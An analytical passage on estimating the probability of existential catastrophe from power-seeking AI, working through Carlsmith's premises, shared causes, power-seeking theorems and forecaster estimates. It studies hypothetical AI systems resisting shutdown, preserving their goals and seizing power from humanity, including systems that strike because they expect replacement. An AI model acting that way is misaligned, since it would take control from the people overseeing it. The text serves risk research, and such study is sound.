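He is probably right about the difficulty of the problem itself. But developers' chances of solving it also depend on how much research has been done by the time they need the answer. Soares told him that humanity's odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070. So the date AI arrives can affect whether alignment succeeds, even if it doesn't affect how hard alignment is.

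Both kinds of correlation enter the calculation in the same way, but they call for different responses. A backup generator can protect two pumps from the same power cut. By contrast, research might reveal how hard alignment fundamentally is, but nobody can change it. How strongly AI systems tend to seek power is another such unknown, shared by every route that involves power-seeking.

Carlsmith also sketched an argument with only two premises: AGI arrives by 2070, and the people at MIRI are right about how likely doom is if it does. This suggests a quick test of his own numbers. Once APS systems are possible and affordable, Soares's figures imply a risk of about 90% and Carlsmith's original ones about 8%. A 9% chance that Soares is right is enough to produce a risk of 8%, before adding any risk from the futures in which he is wrong. Accepting Carlsmith's 8% therefore requires more than 91%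 confidence that Soares is wrong. The test is crude, because Soares could be right about some things and wrong about others, but few people who find the question hard would claim that much confidence.

### When one route makes another less likely

A shared cause can also make one route more likely and another less likely. Barak groups the ways AI could turn out very badly into overlapping families, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, a few people seizing power, and authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand. He points out that a measure against one may make another worse. If governments restrict the most advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, terrorists will find it harder to misuse, but those organisations will gain power over everyone else. Letting everyone use it has the opposite effects.

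Some of his families put people in charge, so they fall outside Carlsmith's premises, but routes to disempowerment by AI can conflict in the same way. Giving one trusted AI system the power to stop all its rivals would protect people from the rivals but leave people defenceless if that system turned out to be misaligned.

Negative dependence of this kind usually changes the total very little when the routes are unlikely. Suppose misuse and a seizure of power each have a 10% chance overall. In half of futures, access is restricted, so misuse has a 2% chance and a seizure of power 18%. In the other half, the figures are swapped. The chance of at least one is then 19.6%, compared with 19% if the two were independent, and no form of dependence could raise it above 20%. The effect can be larger for likely routes. Two routes with a 40% chance each give a total of 64% if they are independent and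 80% if they never happen together.

Whether routes share causes matters more to someone choosing a policy. If a restriction cut the chance of misuse from 10% to 5% and changed nothing else, it would lower the total risk from 19% to 14.5%. If it also raised the chance of a seizure of power from 10% to 15%, the total would stay at about 19%.

Barak guesses that if AI ends badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" in which several problems combine. He compares this to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government withdraws new models from general use, and a secret race with China follows. The race ends when one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

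Neither the job losses nor the terrorist attack would be a catastrophe on its own, so a list of only the troubles that would lead to catastrophe by themselves leaves this story out. The sum of the routes' probabilities is an upper limit on the risk only if the list also includes combinations like this one.

### A procedure for shared causes

Carlsmith's advice to make a shared cause into a premise works for routes as well. Name the cause and give it a probability. Then estimate each route's chance with the cause present and again with it absent, and combine the cases. If $c$ stands for a case, and the routes are independent within each case,

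$$P(\text{at least one}) = \sum_c P(c)\Bigl[1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - P(R_i \mid c)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This example uses illustrative numbers for two of the candidate causes. A fast take-off has a 30% chance, and a poor response from governments and companies has a 50% chance. The two are independent, and there are six routes.

| Case | Chance of the case | Each route | At least one route |
|---|---|---|---|
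| Fast take-off, poor response | 15% | 30% | 88% |
| Fast take-off, good response | 15% | 12% | 54% |
| Gradual take-off, poor response | 35% | 8% | 39% |
| Gradual take-off, good response | 35% | 1% | 6% |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each case gives a total of 37%. Each route has about a 9.5% chance overall, so treating the routes as independent would give 45%. Allowing for take-off but not the response would give 40%, so in this example finding one important cause removes more than half of the error.

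The number of estimates grows quickly as one adds causes. Three causes make eight cases, so six routes need 48 estimates. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows running to each event from the factors that directly affect it, can reduce this number. Each route then needs estimates only for the factors with arrows pointing to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses these networks for cyberattacks carried out with AI, partly to make its assumptions clear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that simpler models often treat variables as independent, but that large networks are hard to compute and to fill with numbers.

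For each route, your estimates for the separate cases should average to the probability you first gave it. If they don't, it helps to decide which figure you believe before combining anything.

You can check for a missed cause by imagining, within one case, that you learn one route really would lead to catastrophe. If this would raise your estimates for the other routes, the routes probably share a cause you haven't named. In the theatre example, if the actors' illnesses were still correlated after you knew about the food, the actors might both be catching something backstage. You would then need to know about both the food and the infection before you could treat the illnesses as independent. Two routes can also stay correlated because they partly describe the same events. The list then needs correcting, and there may be no further cause to find.

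Koessler and Schuett describe a more systematic version called cross-impact analysis. Experts estimate the probability of each event by itself and then given each of the other events. These answers must be consistent. If route A has a 10% chance, route B has a 5% chance, and B has a 40% chance given A, then the chance of both is 4%, so A must have an 80% chance given B. Koessler and Schuett found no studies of whether the method makes forecasts more accurate. They also warn that the simulations people usually run with it focus on the most likely outcomes and may neglect catastrophes.

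A person can ask the same questions without software. In the model with a 20% chance of a bad world, learning that one route leads to catastrophe should raise the probability of each of the others from 10% to about 33%. Someone who would raise it to 60% thinks the routes are more closely linked than they are in that model, and should look for a stronger shared cause or a second one.

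## Working out how strong the tendency to seek power must be

Thorstad thinks the case for catastrophe needs strong convergence, the claim that almost any capable, misaligned agent will seek power on a scale that threatens humanity. Many people who call AI risk disjunctive think there are many routes to catastrophe. Someone who finds both claims plausible might conclude that many routes could make up for a weak tendency to seek power, so weak convergence would be enough. Something with a one in a thousand chance, for example, will almost certainly happen at least once in ten thousand independent tries.

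Whether this works depends on what there are many of.

### Many reasons, many systems or many ways to succeed

An AI system might have several reasons to seek power, and instrumental convergence is only one of them. Tarsney allows that an agent might want power for its own sake. Developers might also unknowingly reward a system for gaining influence during training. If any one reason is enough, the case for worry can hold even if another fails. If three independent reasons each have a 10% chance of applying, there is a 27% chance that at least one does. But the reasons must be separate, so a system competing for computing power because it helps with its other goals is an example of instrumental convergence and shouldn't be counted as another reason.

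There might also be many AI systems, each used many times, which matters if they rarely act on the tendency to seek power. Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence requires only that a misaligned planner seek power on *some* possible input, and the more inputs a system receives, the more likely it is to receive one of those. But having more systems doesn't make a seizure of power more likely if none of them has any tendency to seek it.

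Or there might be many ways for an attempt to succeed, such as hacking, persuasion and new weapons. If a system has a 1% chance of trying to take over, its chance of taking over is at most 1%, even if it has a hundred ways of succeeding.

So only other reasons for AI systems to seek power can replace instrumental convergence. Adding more systems, occasions or ways to succeed cannot replace it, because every one of those routes still depends on the tendency to seek power.

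### A formula for many weak chances

Let $c$ be the probability that the tendency exists, meaning that the AI systems people build are disposed, in at least some circumstances, to seek power on a scale that threatens humanity. If the tendency exists, $q$ is the chance that a given system acts on it and $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. $N$ is the number of independent trials, each with one system and one opportunity.

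If the tendency exists, a single system takes over with probability $qs$. By the same rule as for independent routes, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent systems does so is $1 - (1 - qs)^N$. If the tendency doesn't exist, this kind of catastrophe can't happen. The total is therefore

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = c \times \bigl[1 - (1 - qs)^N\bigr]$$

This is the earlier calculation for a shared cause, in the special case where the good world is completely safe. It leaves out catastrophes that can happen without power-seeking, such as people voluntarily handing everything over to AI systems.

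Suppose $c$ is 30%, and $q$ and $s$ are both 1%. Each system then has a one in ten thousand chance of taking over if the tendency exists.

| Independent trials | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 19% |
| 100,000 | just under 30% |
| 1,000,000 | just under 30% |

So the claim is partly right. Ten thousand systems that almost never seek power, and almost never succeed when they do, can together pose a 19% risk. But the total can never exceed $c$, the chance that the tendency exists. Someone who puts that chance at 2% can't get a risk above 2% from these routes, however many systems there are.

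It's easy to apply a doubt to the wrong variable in this formula. Two people might both say that a given AI system has a 1% chance of seeking power. One thinks the argument for power-seeking is probably wrong, but that if it's right, every system will seek power, so her $c$ is 1% and her $q$ is 100%. The other is sure that the tendency exists but thinks each system will act on it only 1% of the time, so his $c$ is 100% and his $q$ is 1%. If every attempt succeeds and there are 100 independent systems, her estimate of the risk is 1% and his is 63%.

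Having a large number of systems offsets only the second kind of doubt. Much of the philosophical criticism of instrumental convergence raises the first kind, because it questions whether the arguments for the tendency are any good. If they are bad, they give no reason to expect the tendency in any of the ten thousand systems.

One can also turn the formula round and ask how large $q$ must be to produce a given risk $R$:

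$$q = \frac{1 - (1 - R/c)^{1/N}}{s}$$

The next table gives the answer for a 10% risk, still with $c$ at 30%.

| Independent trials | If 1% of attempts succeed | If 10% succeed | If 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 78% | 16% |
| 100 | 40% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.008% |

The required tendency ranges from tiny to impossibly high, so nobody can say in general how strong it must be. One can't look up "weak convergence" in this table either, because it means only that misaligned agents are somewhat more likely to seek power than they would otherwise be. A rise from 0.01% to 0.012% fits that description, and so does a rise from 50% to 60%. The risk depends on the final probability, which one can't work out from knowing only that the rise was small.

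### Copies of the same system

$N$ counts independent trials, and copies of one AI system aren't independent. They have had the same training, so if one copy lets an opportunity pass, the others are more likely to do so too. If 10,000 copies behave like 5 independent systems, the 19% becomes

$$0.3 \times \bigl[1 - (1 - 0.0001)^5\bigr] \approx 0.015\%$$

which is more than a thousand times lower.

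Copies that act together might be much more likely to succeed than one acting alone. But even if a group that acted were certain to succeed, five groups, each with a 1% chance of acting, would give a total of only 1.5%. To get back to 19%, each group would need about an 18% chance of acting, which is no longer such a weak tendency.

Assuming that copies always agree is as much a simplification as assuming that they act completely independently, since copies get different instructions and work in different settings. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between.

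Suppose there are five groups of 2,000 copies. Each group has a 10% chance of having acquired the disposition in training, and in a group that has it, each copy acts on it 10% of the time. Any given copy still has a 1% chance of acting, and each attempt still has a 1% chance of success. A group with the disposition would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success, and the total comes to about 11%.

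| How the 10,000 copies behave | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All independent | 19% |
| Five groups, with some variation inside each | 11% |
| Five groups that each act as one, and always succeed | 1.5% |
| Five groups that each act as one, and succeed 1% of the time | 0.015% |

Every row starts from the same 1% chance that a given copy seeks power. Anyone who uses such a figure has to specify whether it applies to each copy independently or to all of them together. With 2,000 independent copies, it is practically certain that at least one will seek power, but if the copies all behave the same way, the chance that any of them does is still 1%. A good way to tell which is meant is to ask what share of the other copies would probably seek power if one did.

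### Systems that expect to win

So far $q$ and $s$ have been separate numbers, but a rational agent would consider its chance of success before deciding whether to try. Suppose a failed attempt is worth 0 to the agent, complete power is worth 1, and carrying on without an attempt is worth $v$. The expected value of an attempt is then $s$, so the agent should try only if $s$ is greater than $v$. If its chance of success is 1%, it would try only if $v$ were below 0.01, which means that carrying on is worth almost nothing to it compared with complete power.

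For illustration, suppose $v$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then the share of agents that would make the attempt equals the chance that it succeeds, so $q = s$. With $c$ still at 30%, the following cases are equally dangerous:

- 10,000 independent systems, each with a 1% chance of success
- 100 independent systems, each with a 10% chance
- one system with an 80% chance

All of them give a total of 19%. When the chance of success rises tenfold, the number of systems needed falls a hundredfold, because a larger share of systems try and a larger share of attempts succeed. The systems' capability therefore matters more here than their number.

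This fits Tarsney's finding that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance at near-absolute power. He expects such power to tempt most rational agents unless they would lose a great deal by seeking it or their prospects without it are already very good. He hasn't put numbers on this. He thinks the most interesting thing to calculate is how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and would lose a lot by failing. But this would require realistic assumptions about the agent's goals and what it stands to lose, which nobody has yet supplied. An agent that expects its developers to replace it soon might have a very low $v$. The weak systems in Sotala's scenario, which attack early because they expect a rival to move first, might also have a very low $v$.

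Many weak systems would also leave evidence of their failed attempts. With 10,000 systems and $q$ and $s$ both at 1%, there would be about 100 attempts, and about 99 would fail. The formula assumes that nobody reacts to these failures. If people shut everything down after ten failed attempts, the chance that one of the first ten attempts succeeds is about 10%, and the total falls from 19% to about 2.9%.

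Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about whether people would react. Even if people would, they could react only to the attempts they noticed. If nine in ten failed attempts went unnoticed, about a hundred attempts would occur before people had seen ten, and the total would be back near 19%. A single system with an 80% chance of success would probably give no warning of this kind.

Catastrophe might not require any single attempt to succeed completely. Carlsmith writes that humans could end up permanently disempowered if the systems are capable enough or if enough such failures occur. Suppose each system that seeks power gains a little and keeps it, and humanity loses control once enough systems have done this. With 10,000 independent systems and $q$ at 1%, the number that seek power will nearly always be between 70 and 130. Humanity is almost certainly safe if it could withstand 150, but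 if it could withstand only 50, catastrophe is almost certain given that the tendency exists, and the total probability of catastrophe is about 30%. A small change in $q$ can therefore change the total greatly, though the total cannot exceed $c$.

### What the theorems show about randomly chosen goals

The formula needs values for $c$ and $q$, which several researchers have tried to estimate by pure reasoning. They imagine an agent with randomly chosen goals and ask what it would probably do.

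*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, contains one of the best-known results. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and examine which action would be best if the rewards were shuffled among the states. An action that leads to a region with more options than another is better in at least as many shuffles as it is worse. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so it tends to be the worse choice. For example, if the agent could instead end up in any of three other states, the highest reward lies outside shutdown in three out of four shuffles.

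This is a bias in $q$ toward keeping options open. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might plausibly seek power on a large scale, and they leave extending the theory from ideal agents to trained ones for later work.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, she is more likely to prefer those with more predictable results, but the difference can be small. In one of his examples, her chances of choosing the three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

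When one choice leads to others, he finds two more biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, because if she changes them she may later choose things she doesn't now want. In his simplest example, if how much she likes each outcome is drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. She also tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees ten prizes one at a time, and the game ends when she takes one. She will take the first only if she likes it better than all the rest, so nine times out of ten she waits.

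That is a strong bias, but Gallow doesn't think it amounts to seeking power, or even to staying alive. The same bias would draw Sia toward a round of Russian roulette that gives her another choice if she survives, rather than a safe option that ends the game. Killing everyone could also leave her with fewer decisions to make, since other agents tend to force decisions on each other. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that one bias favors plans that involve gaining power, because there are more of them, and another counts against them, because their results are less predictable. He had no idea which was stronger.

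*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias toward preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow also stresses that being *more* likely to do something doesn't make an agent likely to do it. A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Likewise, weak convergence doesn't establish a value for $q$.

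The gap cuts both ways, however. Gallow proves that if Sia has $n$ actions to choose from, and the different actions always have distinguishable outcomes, her chance of choosing any given one is at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$$

With three actions, that is 25%. If one of the three is to disempower humanity, an agent with no bias toward power still has at least a 25% chance of doing it, far more than the 1% in the examples above. With ten actions the guaranteed minimum is only 0.2%, so the result depends heavily on how finely one divides up the agent's options, as it does with lists of routes. Either way, showing that the agent has no bias toward power is not enough to show that $q$ is small.

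Tarsney's result looks more favourable to instrumental convergence. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it allows more in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and may accept some risk to get it. His result makes seeking power the default in choices like these, but only for agents with random goals.

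Real options can seldom be ranked so easily, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% chance. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with all the others will choose the first option. But an agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else will choose the second, because the first would give it only an 11% chance of getting what it wants. Which option offers more power therefore depends on the agent's preferences.

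Gallow and Tarsney agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that random agents lean toward choices that keep more possibilities open. Tarsney calls this seeking power, but Gallow doesn't think it should be called that. The risk to humanity depends mainly on whether an agent that gains power reduces ours, and Tarsney says this isn't always so. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings and nobody has lost any. He thinks one agent's gain in power does at least partly reduce the power of others when they want different things and won't give way, but his theorems don't cover this case.

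### Do random goals describe real AI systems?

All these results bear on $q$ for agents with randomly drawn goals. They don't show that real systems will resemble such agents, as Tarsney and Gallow both say. Thorstad's objections matter most here. He concludes that the leading arguments establish neither a bias nor a default toward catastrophic power-seeking in the systems people will build. In the formula, this is mostly a doubt about $c$.

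Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an AI system's designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices developers make, and a result about random goals shows at most that developers should make some choices. He also objects to treating an agent as clever enough to overthrow humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. He adds that many of the theorems are about avoiding shutdown or keeping options open, and come without a detailed explanation of how this would lead to everyone being disempowered.

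In a later paper, Thorstad objects to the method of counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. While there, the agent engages only in harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem that implies most agents avoid shutdown also implies that most of them tend to enter Dreamland. A proponent of the theorem could accept this, but then there is an easy way to make AI systems harmless. They could instead reply that no sensible agent would be swayed by the number of nearly identical states, but then it's unclear why the number of states should be evidence about shutdown.

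Dreamland raises a familiar problem for counting arguments in general, because splitting one possibility into many shouldn't change its probability. It isn't a practical safety proposal, since an agent whose goals concern the outside world would see Dreamland as a single place where it achieves nothing, however many rooms there were. But this assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorems were meant to avoid such assumptions.

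Thorstad makes the same point about himself. He could help an old woman across the road or rob her, and he much prefers to help. Half of the possible ways to shuffle his values would favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three quarters would favour some crime. Yet these extra options don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

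How far this carries over depends on whether training shapes an AI system's values as reliably as upbringing shaped his. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong. One system learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests, and another put a bucket over its head so that it would see fewer tomatoes that needed water. He thinks such mistakes become rarer and smaller as systems learn from more varied data, and that no known example comes close to the indifference to human beings that a takeover would require. Even a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, so $c$ should be the probability of severe misalignment, which is lower than the probability of any misalignment.

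Thorstad also tried an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, who imagined an AI system that gives everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer sooner. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose it was superintelligent and had only that aim, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power. As Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, a system that intended to take over would have every reason to give the same answer.

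Tarsney considers agents that simply dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, such a dislike is as likely as a taste for power, so the two roughly cancel out. But developers know something about the goals they are training for, and presumably they would try to train in the dislike. Carlsmith's third premise, the difficulty of alignment, concerns whether they can, and theorems about random goals can't settle that question.

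### What the people who expect disaster assume

Defenders of the disjunctive view don't rely on weak convergence, which would require a large $N$. In his 2023 essay for MIRI, Bensinger asks readers to imagine a plan drawn at random from all those that would achieve some superhuman feat, such as running human brains on computers at high speed. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because almost any goal this hard is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats, and people are made of useful atoms and might build a rival AI. He says this holds for the "vast majority" of such plans.

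That is strong convergence, which means $q$ is close to 100%. So is $s$, because he also expects AI systems to outperform human scientists almost immediately. If $c$, $q$ and $s$ are all 95%, a single system produces a risk of 86% and ten thousand can raise it only to 95%, so nearly all of the risk is present with the first system.

Bensinger's argument also assumes that current methods are leading toward systems more like randomly drawn plans than like a civilisation of brilliant and humane people. He grants in a footnote that neither comparison describes them particularly well. Thorstad's complaint about designers applies fully to this assumption, and pointing to many routes doesn't answer it.

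Soares has also argued for a strong default. He and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen built a formal model to support the claim that advanced AI systems would, by default, have incentives to gather resources. As Thorstad describes the model, an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe. It doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so whenever the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. Thorstad thinks the result is mostly about what the agent is willing to sacrifice. If it valued the people living in a region highly enough, it would leave them alone.

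Bensinger thinks the disjunctive framing only shows how someone could reasonably arrive at a high estimate of the risk if enough evidence pointed that way. He says it isn't a conclusive argument for a high risk on its own, and points out that NASA usually launches its rockets successfully, although a launch needs many things to go right at once.

Carlsmith's chain allows few extra routes that avoid the question of convergence. He expects strategic planners to seek power by default, and these are nearly the same systems that his first premise describes. So if that premise is false on some route, we can't assume without further argument that $c$ and $q$ have the same values there as on the routes inside the chain.

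Thorstad wants evidence that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue catastrophic amounts of power. Carlsmith's fourth premise, however, is the weaker claim that *some* deployed systems will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage, and he gives it 65%. If one system could do that much damage alone, and there were five independent systems, each would need about a 19% chance of doing it to reach 65%. With ten thousand, each would need only about 0.01%. The premise can therefore be true even if most misaligned systems never seek power. But it already allows for there being many systems, so anyone who accepts the 65% and then raises the total because there will be many AI systems has counted them twice.

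## Checking the result against forecasts and other breakdowns

Someone who works through both a premise chain and a list of survival conditions may get two very different estimates of the risk. They can compare these with a direct estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, made before splitting it into steps. The direct estimate isn't necessarily the best of the three, but if they differ, at least one of the numbers behind them is wrong, and the person can look for it.

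The result, the forecasts and the other breakdowns all have to be about the same outcome by the same date, which is hard to arrange. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their probabilities on a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. One reviewer, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, wrote that he wasn't sure what counts as permanent disempowerment. He asked whether it would include a world, described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which emulated human brains have taken over, and he could see a case for answering either way. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations are human and, if they aren't, on how intentional the change was. Two people who settle this differently will give different probabilities even if they expect the same future.

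### Finding the step where the estimates part

It's best to write down the direct estimate first, because someone who has just multiplied six numbers knows which answer would look consistent. If the direct estimate differs from the product, the person can also estimate the probability of each milestone directly. The next table shows these estimates for an invented person who accepts each of Carlsmith's premise probabilities but directly estimates the probability of the catastrophe at 12%.

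| Premises true so far | Product | Direct guess | Latest premise, as stated | Latest premise, as the guesses imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 1 and 2 | 52% | 50% | 80% | 77% |
| 1 to 3 | 21% | 22% | 40% | 44% |
| 1 to 4 | 14% | 17% | 65% | 77% |
| 1 to 5 | 5.4% | 13% | 40% | 76% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12% | 95% | 92% |

Each figure in the last column is a direct guess divided by the guess above it. The two methods roughly agree up to a trillion dollars of damage (premise 4). After that, the product falls by more than half, while the direct guess falls much less. The person gave premise 5 a 40% chance when they considered it alone, but their direct guesses imply 76%.

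The same step can expose a conflict with a survival list. Suppose one condition on this person's list is that governments rein in AI systems after a disaster that large, and they give it 25%. Their 40% for premise 5 implies a 60% chance that humanity keeps some of its power after such a disaster. Both figures can be right only if humanity has other good ways to recover. The person can then think specifically about what people would do after a trillion dollars of damage.

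### What Carlsmith's reviewers answered

Twelve reviewers of the report, including Soares, Thorstad and Tarsney, gave numerical estimates. The table shows the ten who gave a probability for each of the first five premises.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Reviewer's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
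| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
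| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

Soares used the three-premise version. The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave no number for premise 3 and put the total below 0.001%. The median of the twelve totals is a little under 3%, but the highest is nearly four million times the lowest.

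Nine of the ten totals in the table match the product, allowing for rounding. Most of the reviewers probably multiplied to get their totals instead of estimating them separately, so the match is unimpressive.

The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, whose total is 21 percentage points above his product. Routes to catastrophe outside the premises could explain this gap only if they were very common. He gives a 77% chance that APS systems arrive by 2070, and his premises multiply to a 44% chance of catastrophe. That leaves a 33% chance that the systems arrive but a later premise fails. If the extra 21 points also involve APS systems, almost two thirds of those cases must end in catastrophe anyway. It's more likely that he thinks multiplying his premises gives too low a number, since he raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review. He may also have had a broader kind of catastrophe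 in mind.

Eli Lifland, the reviewer who compared the problem to board games, got 30% from the premises and predicted a 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe that comes about through AI. He therefore adds five to ten percentage points for everything the premises leave out, whereas Carlsmith, who considers only power-seeking, adds one or two.

Dividing one reviewer's probability for each premise by another's shows where they disagree. The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities is more than a hundred times Garfinkel's. A factor of 5 comes from premise 3 (the difficulty of alignment), about 3 from premise 5, and 2.6 from the arrival of APS systems. The other three premises account for the remaining factor of 2.6.

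Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He also pointed out that thousands of people and many pieces of software share the engineering work for something like the International Space Station. AI might do such work in the same way, through many specialised systems. In that case, he thinks human institutions would be a better comparison than human evolution or psychology, and he'd be more optimistic if power-seeking came only from how the systems interact. Carlsmith shared the optimism but noted that the individual systems and the whole could both be inscrutable. This disagreement is about AI, so rearranging the premises wouldn't resolve it.

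Thorstad's total is as low as 0.00002% mostly because of two estimates, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. Replacing each with Carlsmith's 40% raises the total to 0.7%. Whether Thorstad's total is reasonable therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can be 99.9% sure that premise 3 is false, and 99.5% sure that humanity would recover if premise 3 were true and the damage had already passed a trillion dollars.

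### What the superforecasters answered

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, mostly a few months or years ahead. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of them to review the report. Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the results. At least ten forecasters first answered alone. They then worked as a team on a shared platform, where they could challenge each other and other superforecasters could join in. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

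| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Direct estimate that all six are true | about 5% | 1% |

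The superforecasters' median probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. Their estimates of the chance of trillion-dollar damage are close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. They differ most on the last two premises, where the superforecasters' medians multiply to 2% and Carlsmith's probabilities to 38%.

The superforecasters apparently expect that AI systems will cause serious trouble but that people will bring it under control. Part of the gap between their estimate and Carlsmith's comes from premise 6, which is about whether a future without human control would be bad rather than about what will happen. Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics and saw less reason to defer to the superforecasters on it. If his 95% for this premise replaced their 40%, the product of their estimates would still be only 0.5%.

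He didn't change his mind much. Their written arguments hadn't moved him, and he wasn't sure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to 2070. He already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, since he would have raised it, or at least become more confident in it, if their estimates had been higher.

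The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is consistent with their 1% estimate because the 2.4% covers 130 more years and doesn't require all six premises to be true.

### Did multiplying lower the estimates?

The superforecasters' direct estimate is about five times the product of their medians, which looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. A survey from the year before had a similar result. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for both kinds of estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for a 2022 essay competition. The questions were about catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, given that someone invents it, and set no deadline.

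| Who answered | Direct estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 1% | 0.2% |
| Bates's 42 respondents (averages) | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 of them who called themselves experts (averages) | 39.1% | 29.6% |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 44% |

The product is lower in every row. In the first three rows, though, it doesn't come from any one person's estimates, and that alone could explain why it is lower.

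Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to two premises. The first gives them 100% and 20%, the second gives them 20% and 100%, and the third gives both 20%. Multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities gives 20%, 20% and 4% for the conclusion, so the median forecast is 20%. But the median for each premise is also 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. This is a fivefold gap, the same size as the superforecasters', even though each of the three forecasters is consistent.

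Multiplying averages causes a similar problem. If half of a group gives 90% to both premises and the other half gives 10% to both, each premise averages 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Multiplying each person's own estimates gives 81% for half the group and 1% for the rest, which averages 41%. People who are pessimistic about one premise probably tend to be pessimistic about the others, so this effect could easily account for the difference between 18.7% and 23.2%. Some of Bates's respondents may also have included routes that his chain left out.

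Good Judgment asked each superforecaster whether their multiplied estimate differed much from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. That allows a comparison between two estimates from the same person, which group medians don't. The individual cases here are Kokotajlo and Soares. Soares's total fell from 77% to 69% on the longer list. Both already suspected that the method was biased, so they aren't a fair sample. The evidence is consistent with multiplying lowering people's estimates, but it is limited, and it gives no reason to think the effect is nearly as large as the gap between 5% and 77%.

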